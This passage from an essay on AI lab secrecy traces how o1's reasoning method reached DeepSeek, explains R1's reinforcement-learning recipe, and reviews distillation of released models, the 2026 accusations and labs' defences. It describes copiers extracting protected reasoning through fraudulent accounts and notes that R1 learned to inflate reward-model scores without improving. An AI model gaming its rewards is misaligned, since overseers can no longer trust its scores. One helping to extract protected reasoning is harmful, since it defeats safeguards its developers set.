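Epoch AI cites an economic finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their total research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. That benefit is real but far too small to offset a tenfold difference in compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor stand-in for the quality of AI models, and it does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could narrow the gap. It thinks training on a stronger model's answers helps smaller labs more than copying its methods does, though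 probably still not enough to make up for the difference in compute.

This reply weakens one version of the sceptical view, in which rivals soon match the leaders whatever anybody does, but it helps Aschenbrenner much less. If compute largely decides who leads, a leak harms the leader less than he feared, and the case for spending heavily on secrecy is weaker. His argument depends on methods being powerful enough to overcome a large advantage in chips, and Epoch AI doubts that they usually are. That doubt depends on the gap in compute staying large. Between two developers with similar amounts of compute, a method that only one of them has could decide which is ahead.

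### What a stolen method is still worth

The three claims imply that secrecy adds little time to a lead, because rivals would soon have had the method or something like it. A stolen method still has value. If a rival would have taken four months to find it, the theft is worth up to four months' use of it, plus the cost of finding it.

Another reader of Shlegeris's essay thought that seeing all of a lab's internal information would be worth less than being able to run one's own experiments and learn from them. That probably applies to thieves as well, since a developer that copies a recipe without having worked through the failures behind it may not know how to adapt it to different data or hardware.

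A rival that steals a method during development can start its training run months earlier than one that learns of it from a product launch, and might release a comparable model at about the same time as the owner. Epoch AI's three-month training delay protects a lab even when outsiders copy its product quickly, but not when a spy has already been reading its research notes.

The sceptical view that secrecy does little to preserve a lead is weakest against a thief with lasting access. Suppose a rival would need six months to rediscover each new method at a lab. A single theft gives the rival a six-month start on one method, and then the benefit ends. A spy who stays in place gives it that start on every new method, so the rival's knowledge stays about six months ahead of what its own research would have produced. Faster rediscovery shrinks this advantage, but it lasts until the lab finds the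 spy.

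## How o1's method reached DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is the closest we have to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's argument. Tighter security could have delayed R1 only if DeepSeek got the method from inside OpenAI. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so most of the evidence comes from R1's training recipe, its timing and what people at both companies have said.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version with a long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers normally then train such a model to imitate many good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped this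 step for an experimental model, R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

R1-Zero learned from questions that a program could mark. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. On programming problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The program did not check the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

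DeepSeek used these rewards to train the model with a rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question 16 times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, with the difference divided by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

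Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, leaving aside the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is almost +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already gets hard problems right some of the time.

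GRPO also limits how much any one update can change the model, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Unlike an older rule, proximal policy optimization (PPO), it doesn't need a second network of about the same size as the model to predict from a half-written answer how well it will turn out. That second network takes a lot of computation, and it works badly for long reasoning because the model may later change its approach.

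Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME exams rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model began to check and revise its work. Nobody had written examples of this for R1-Zero to copy. The base model was partly responsible, since its training text contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code.

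R1-Zero's solutions, however, were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions. To make them, it took correct answers from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and had a language model rewrite others to match. In the second stage, it used reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language. In the third, it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, which combined good solutions from the improved model with non-reasoning material.

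In the final stage, DeepSeek added rewards from models that predict which answers people would find helpful or safe. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model tended to learn to raise its reward scores without improving. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, DeepSeek could use these less reliable rewards only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

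DeepSeek compared the results with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, saying that o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
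| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek could compare them. R1 did best on mathematics and lagged well behind on factual recall. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so R1 had not just memorized old exams. R1-Zero's results are more relevant to where the method came from, because it was trained without any worked examples. It came within two points of o1 on the 2024 AIME and equalled it on GPQA.

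### What was public before o1

DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model about a hundredth the size of R1 and raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. At least eight of the paper's eleven authors were later core contributors to R1. DeepSeek therefore already had a team working on reinforcement learning for mathematics.

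Most of the other ingredients were public too. PPO dates from 2017, and DeepSeek found that with careful tuning it came close to GRPO on one mathematics test, so a lab could probably have managed without GRPO. The benefit of having a model write out its working was also well known. Before R1 appeared, Jesse Hoogland tried to work out OpenAI's method in *o1 a technical primer*, which cites several earlier papers in which researchers had a model attempt problems many times and trained it on the attempts that passed a check.

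But nobody outside OpenAI had publicly shown how well these ingredients worked at large scale. DeepSeek's early experiments could easily have persuaded it that the ingredients did not work. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the small models repeated themselves and did not reason any better. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it switched to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

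This is a little like Bothe's mistake with graphite. DeepSeek does not say when it ran the small-model experiments, or whether o1 persuaded it to continue. If o1 did, the news that the method worked was more useful to DeepSeek than the details.

### Theft from OpenAI

No public evidence shows that anyone stole the method from OpenAI's systems. When OpenAI and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of copying in January 2025, neither disclosed specific evidence of intellectual property theft, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). They alleged distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but not to a lab's files.

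*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a later accusation that DeepSeek got answers from ChatGPT through intermediaries. Although "stole" can sound like a claim of a break-in, the text contains no allegation that anyone took OpenAI's code or research notes.

DeepSeek's reported failures are also some evidence against theft. It tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer, but found that steps were hard to define and hard to check automatically, and that the model could easily exploit the scoring. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique AlphaGo used to explore possible moves, but found that a language model has far too many possible continuations to explore. A company with OpenAI's recipe would have had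 less reason to spend time on either.

This evidence isn't strong. A company may steal only part of a method, and it could still publish a list of failed approaches afterward. Referees can check whether a method works, but not how the company learned of it. A competent intelligence service would also try to leave no trace, so the lack of public evidence of theft means less than it would for an ordinary burglary.

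Of the ways o1's method could have reached DeepSeek, theft is the one lab security is best placed to block, through compartmentalization, staff vetting and system monitoring. These measures would have delayed R1 only if someone stole the method and the theft gave DeepSeek a head start on what it could learn from o1's launch. No Chinese company released a comparable model before that launch, so the record shows no sign of a head start.

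### Rumours, press leaks and staff moves

Information did leak from OpenAI, as Reuters' reports on Q* and Strawberry showed. The code name was well known by the time o1 came out, and *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) introduced the models as the ones rumoured as "strawberry". But Reuters did not explain how OpenAI had trained the system, so its reports would have been little help to an engineer.

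If the details had spread through gossip, OpenAI's American competitors should have benefited most, because they hired from the same pool of researchers and their staff socialised together. Yet they also took months. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. DeepSeek had released a preview in November, as had another Chinese company, Alibaba, with QwQ. Release dates are an imperfect guide to when a lab has a method working. If the rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique in two weeks is true, it kept the result to itself for months. Companies also choose when to release a model for many reasons, so the fact that two Chinese companies were among the first to release a rival is weak evidence of espionage.

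Nobody has publicly identified a researcher who took the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's expertise can be explained without one, because the people who developed GRPO went on to build R1.

Stricter compartmentalization might have kept the Strawberry document from Reuters' source, and vetting might have discouraged staff from talking. But the known leaks did not give rivals a working method, so preventing them would probably have gained OpenAI little time.

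### What the launch gave away

Outsiders could infer a lot from OpenAI's announcement of o1, even though it gave little technical detail. One sentence described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively and made efficient use of data. Drawing on a talk by Rush and Ritter, Hoogland concluded from this sentence that o1's novelty was mainly in its data and training process, and that OpenAI hadn't needed a new model design. Noam Brown of OpenAI also said that while researchers were planning how to teach the model habits such as correcting its mistakes, it developed them by itself. Rivals could therefore rule out any theory in which OpenAI had built in these habits by hand.

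Hoogland set out four candidate explanations, all of which involved a verifier, meaning a program or model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The developer could use it to

- keep only the successful attempts and train on those,
- score the individual steps of an attempt,
- steer the model while it writes, as in tree search, or
- stitch several attempts together into one corrected solution.

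Hoogland concluded that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". A reader of the primer found another clue in the test results, which had improved greatly in areas with clear right answers, such as mathematics and code, but hardly at all in creative writing. This suggested that OpenAI had relied on automatic checking.

The announcement narrowed the possibilities, but rivals still had four candidates to test, and outsiders disagreed about which was right. Rush thought that scoring individual steps was the most likely. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described o1 as running a search while it answered, whereas Hoogland thought it used no explicit search. Another reader of the primer warned against drawing any conclusions from a marketing post. DeepSeek tried both step scoring and tree search, abandoned them, and settled on the simpler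 method of rewarding only the result.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, has offered an explanation for why rivals caught up only after the launch. A source he considered credible told him that OpenAI held the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing it, wrongly believing that other leading companies had made similar progress. The launch therefore helped competitors much more than OpenAI expected. Someone asked him what rivals could have learned from it, given that OpenAI had not explained its method and rumours had circulated for months. Greenblatt thought the few details in the launch had helped a good deal, and that rivals got many of them by using the model rather than by reading the announcement. He also thought rivals had not been very motivated to copy OpenAI earlier because they did not know how important the work was or how good the results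 were.

This account is second-hand, and Shlegeris's similar story about OpenAI misjudging its competitors may come from the same source, so it isn't necessarily independent support. But the account fits DeepSeek's record well. In February 2024 DeepSeek already had the training rule and had used it to gain about five points on a mathematics test. In September it learned that another lab had got far larger gains from the same broad approach.

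Security inside a lab cannot protect information that the lab publishes. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and could have written a vaguer announcement, but it could hardly have sold o1 without customers discovering that the model reasoned well.

### Training on o1's answers

OpenAI's main accusation is that DeepSeek distilled its models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" but did not describe it. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper that described using external data to improve the model, but that data need not have come from OpenAI.

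OpenAI made its fullest public case in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. According to the Reuters report in The News, OpenAI claimed to have seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its restrictions. FDD adds that DeepSeek allegedly used third-party routers and unauthorized resellers. But the memo is weak evidence about the original R1, because OpenAI's complaint, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), was that DeepSeek was extracting answers to train the next generation of R1. A company that distilled American models in 2025 may also have done so in 2024, but the memo's newer evidence concerns what DeepSeek did after it already had the method.

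When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to Nature, its researchers told the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but noted that other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it worked without OpenAI's examples.

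The denial does not rule out other uses of OpenAI's text. DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not included them on purpose. R1's fine-tuning data also included non-reasoning material left over from an earlier model, and DeepSeek has not released that material. OpenAI's text could therefore have helped R1 write better general answers.

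OpenAI's text is much less likely to have taught R1 to reason. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for its base model's knowledge, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in the base model would have come from earlier models that were not built to reason this way. The mathematics questions for R1's reinforcement learning came from competitions held before 2023, and R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate. OpenAI also showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so anyone trying to copy the full reasoning would have struggled to collect it.

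DeepSeek also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, too early for it to have learned anything from o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This shows that the method works without o1's answers, although this much smaller model scored far below R1's 80%.

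Distillation, or training on o1's answers, gives a company a better model but doesn't teach it how OpenAI made o1, so it could not have supplied the method DeepSeek published for others to use. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies did gain from distillation in 2025 and 2026, but guarding research notes or vetting employees would not prevent this, because the copying happens through customer accounts. OpenAI could only control who used its models and how much of the reasoning they saw.

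### DeepSeek's own research

Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, has supported the idea that DeepSeek found the method itself. In January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found" some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen knew how o1 worked, and he had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. His remark is compatible with OpenAI's complaint about distillation, which was about data rather than ideas. However, he was judging from a published paper, which could show that DeepSeek's ideas resembled OpenAI's but not how DeepSeek had come by them. He also said only "some" of the ideas, so OpenAI may have kept others to itself.

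Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, similarly wrote that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur.

It is unclear from the paper whether DeepSeek ran the Qwen2-Math-7B experiments "prior to the launch" of o1 or whether only the model itself dates from before the launch. If the experiments came first, DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to produce reasoning before it had seen OpenAI's product, which would be the best evidence of independent discovery in the strict sense. If only the model came first, the experiments show only that the method doesn't depend on o1's text.

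DeepSeek's quick response also suggests that it was well prepared. It released R1-lite-preview about two months after o1-preview, which is little time to form a team, test several approaches and build the software from nothing. The main training run for R1-Zero took only about 198 hours, or just over eight days. Epoch AI assumes that a rival needs around three months to train a model after learning a new method, but that applies to training from scratch. A method that improves an existing model can spread faster, because a rival with a good base model can try it at once.

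Most likely, DeepSeek combined its own research with the news of o1's success. By early 2024 it had the training rule and the team, and it was building larger base models. OpenAI's launch then showed that the approach was worth a serious effort and ruled out some of the alternatives. This is close to what Merton called a multiple discovery, although OpenAI had already announced that such a method existed. Alibaba's QwQ, which Willison lists with R1 among the reasoning models, also suggests that several groups were close. Hoogland had predicted as much before R1 came out, because there were few ingredients and a limited number of ways to combine them.

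Against this route, security at OpenAI could at most have left DeepSeek's researchers unsure for longer whether their work would succeed.

### The ten months before the launch

OpenAI did keep its method from rivals for a while. No competitor released a comparable model in the roughly ten months between the first reports of Q* and the release of o1-preview. OpenAI kept its lead even though it had the security of an ordinary technology company and journalists had already found out about the project.

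Part of the reason may be that there was less to copy than the ten months suggest. A thief who broke in during the first month, when the system was still at grade-school level, would probably have stolen an unfinished method.

Rivals also had little reason to spend heavily on the idea. DeepSeek's GRPO paper was public from February 2024, so any lab could have tried the same rule on a bigger model, but apparently none got far enough to release anything until o1 came out. If Greenblatt is right, they did not know how good the results would be. OpenAI's most valuable secret in those months may therefore have been its test scores. An insider who told a competitor that this kind of training had raised a model's AIME score from 12% to 74% would have revealed more than one who passed on a page of code, because the competitor could have worked out much of the code.

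A secret of that kind is hard to protect because a person can pass it on in one sentence. But the rumours that got out were too vague to have this effect, and ordinary discretion seems to have been enough to keep the secret. Unless there was an unreported theft, tighter security could not have added much. It would have mattered more if a foreign intelligence service had been trying hard to get the results, but public information doesn't show whether one was.

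OpenAI itself ended the secrecy by releasing the model. It could have extended its lead by waiting, but it would have given up the sales, publicity and feedback that came from the launch. According to Greenblatt's source, it also released o1 wrongly believing that its competitors were close behind. If so, OpenAI gave up part of its lead because it did not know how large the lead was. Stricter secrecy across the industry would make such mistakes more common, because each lab would know even less about the others.

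### Why o1's method was easy to copy

o1's method was harder to keep secret than most. The main idea is simply to reward a large language model for correct answers and let it write out working of any length. A rival can test the idea on problems that a program marks and tell from the scores whether it worked. Customers could also see that o1 took longer over harder questions and gave better answers. By contrast, a new way to clean training data, or a model design that is cheaper to run, might be visible to customers only as a lower price.

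DeepSeek was also an unusually capable rival. Its own small-model experiments failed, so a company without a large base model could have read the same announcement, tried the same idea and failed. The recipe then spread much further because DeepSeek published it. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. That later spread isn't evidence of how fast others would have rediscovered the method without the publication.

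The episode most weakens Aschenbrenner's hope that secrecy could leave a rival stuck at the data wall. OpenAI found a way past it, and a Chinese company matched the method about four months after o1's launch, apparently with little need for espionage. His claim about efficiency rests largely on methods that a competitor can't see in the finished product, and R1 is poor evidence about how long those stay secret.

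## What rivals can learn from a released model's answers

A rival that trains on a released model's answers can gain some of the model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. Suppose a lab has a secret way of teaching a model to fix software bugs. Customers never see the method, but they see thousands of fixed bugs, and a competitor can train its own model to produce similar fixes. The lab's advantage then shrinks even though its method stays secret. Aschenbrenner's proposals would not prevent this, because they control what staff and intruders can access.

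### Training on another model's answers

The process resembles the supervised fine-tuning that DeepSeek used on R1, except that a competitor's model, the teacher, writes the examples. The copier trains its own model, the student, to predict each of the teacher's replies from the question, one token at a time. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Training on a released model's answers saves rivals compute because the released model has already found the solutions. A model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a problem it fails on every attempt, but it can still learn from a correct solution to that problem.

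According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some copiers also have Anthropic's model Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had it grade answers against a set of criteria. Such a grader is useful for work such as essay writing, which a simple program can't grade.

A rival copying a model learns the most from its full reasoning. Anthropic compared full reasoning with summaries by training student models on Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found students learned more from exact reasoning, in its case on coding and defensive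 security tasks.

This is a good reason for labs to hide the raw text, but the gap of less than nine points suggests that a student still learns something useful from summaries. How much it learns depends on how well it scored beforehand. Researchers also recovered hidden reasoning from leading models in 2026. A copier may not need an exact record. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier adds reinforcement learning.

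### How much a copier gains

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Because DeepSeek controlled both the teacher and the students, this gives an unusually clear measurement of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. Epoch AI compared the scores of R1 and the distilled models. The table gives each model's size in active parameters, the learned numbers it uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token.

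| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME. Smaller students scored lower, and their scores fell much faster on graduate-level science than on the easier mathematics test. The 7-billion-parameter student still solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, against 22.3% for Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning. The starting models differed, so the comparison is loose, but a small model seems to gain much more from a good teacher than from its own trial and error.

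Training on another model's answers needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The initial training of R1's base model used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many.

Epoch AI tried to express such results in terms of compute. On GPQA, the distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary models with similar scores, and on MATH they needed at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI distrusted these figures because they varied so much between tests, so it looked for models that did well more broadly. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5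 only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI concluded, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several times over, though probably not tenfold. The estimate is rough because tokens and parameters don't convert neatly into compute. A threefold saving would equal about a year of algorithmic progress on Aschenbrenner's trend. A rival could therefore gain about as much through customer accounts as he expected from a year's stolen secrets, but only for abilities that the model it copies already has.

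### What the copier still has to do

Distilled models can be narrow. A rival that trains its model on another model's answers about coding makes it better at coding, but perhaps at nothing else. Epoch AI warns that some distilled models do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general use. For example, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The copier also has to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error to reason well in many settings. That takes practice environments, software to run them and a lot of chips. Distillation gives the copier a better starting point, but a lab with few chips will still struggle with the reinforcement learning.

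Finally, a company that copies a model's answers has to collect new ones whenever a better model comes out. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax, one of the companies it accuses of copying, while MiniMax was still gathering data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that had stolen the method behind Claude could have applied it to its own next model instead.

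### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, including one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

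Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That would be 25 times as much data as DeepSeek used to distill R1. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would total only about 1.5 billion tokens, though some were grading tasks whose value doesn't depend much on length.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

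In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately comment (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

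The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Nobody has independently verified them, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

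In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They listed the American models that each company had allegedly copied, but several of those listed for DeepSeek came out after the original R1 and so could not have helped to train it.

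A long list of copied models doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the official disclosures. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index shows a gap between the best American and Chinese models of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out, and 9 points in November 2025. The gap therefore widened after R1 while, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling heavily. It might have widened further without distillation, and SCSP warns that the scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese engineering.

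### The response in Washington

In April 2026, the White House science office issued a memo claiming that distillation campaigns let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The office promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, ASIS International reported. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

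The US government has been slower to impose penalties. It nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for aiding China's military and intelligence services but held back to avoid inflaming tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese company to its export blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. China had threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

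The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would lead to a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks. Critics described by 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that vary by company and can change often. They want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require published evidence for each accusation. The bill had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, a second, bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on defending against distillation.

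On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published the results of a joint investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The second finding points to a weakness in any defence based on accounts, because a copier can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

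### Defences and what they cost

Defending against distillation is a different task from guarding a secret. In September 2026 OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators did this by using the models, without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. A lab can limit a secret to a few dozen people, but it makes money by answering requests from millions of strangers, and it has to work out which of them are trying to copy its models.

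Labs begin with account checks. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, whose sign-up routes copiers exploited most often. This also makes it harder for genuine applicants to sign up. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, but it has to keep banning them indefinitely because resellers can replace them.

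Anthropic also blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning, and sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard that wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even a small error rate can affect many legitimate users when a company handles so many requests, and some of them now pay for answers they never receive.

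Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei argues that users need to see the reasoning to follow what a model is doing in long automated tasks, because it often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's newer restrictions on stored reasoning also forced some developers to rewrite their software. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers so that they are worse for training. If a lab wrongly suspects a customer, that customer might get worse answers without knowing why.

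Blocking copiers also means turning away paying customers. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and that copiers would move to less protected models if other companies did not block them too. Each company would prefer that the others lose the revenue, much as Aschenbrenner thought each lab would leave it to its competitors to accept the slowdown from strict security.

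A lab can go further and sell its best model only to selected customers, or keep it for itself. This gives up the most revenue, and it may not work for long. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking skills. About five months later, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House committees. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling cyber capabilities from leading American models. Zhipu may have needed only the models on general sale, in which case withholding the best one protects less than it seems to.

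The companies report large improvements from the newer defences. Anthropic said that copiers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI, which describes its measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, tested how often attackers could extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

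Even a reduction of that size may leave a copier with enough text for distillation. Cutting MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens by a factor of 10 to 100 would still leave 1 to 10 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1. The most useful text is probably scarcer than the total suggests, but a 90% cut would not necessarily stop distillation.

There are signs that safeguards against distillation slow rivals down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards. The launch may slip into 2027, partly because of a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. In late November, Z.AI released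 GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it perform as well as models three or four times the size.

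## How much compute an algorithmic lead is worth

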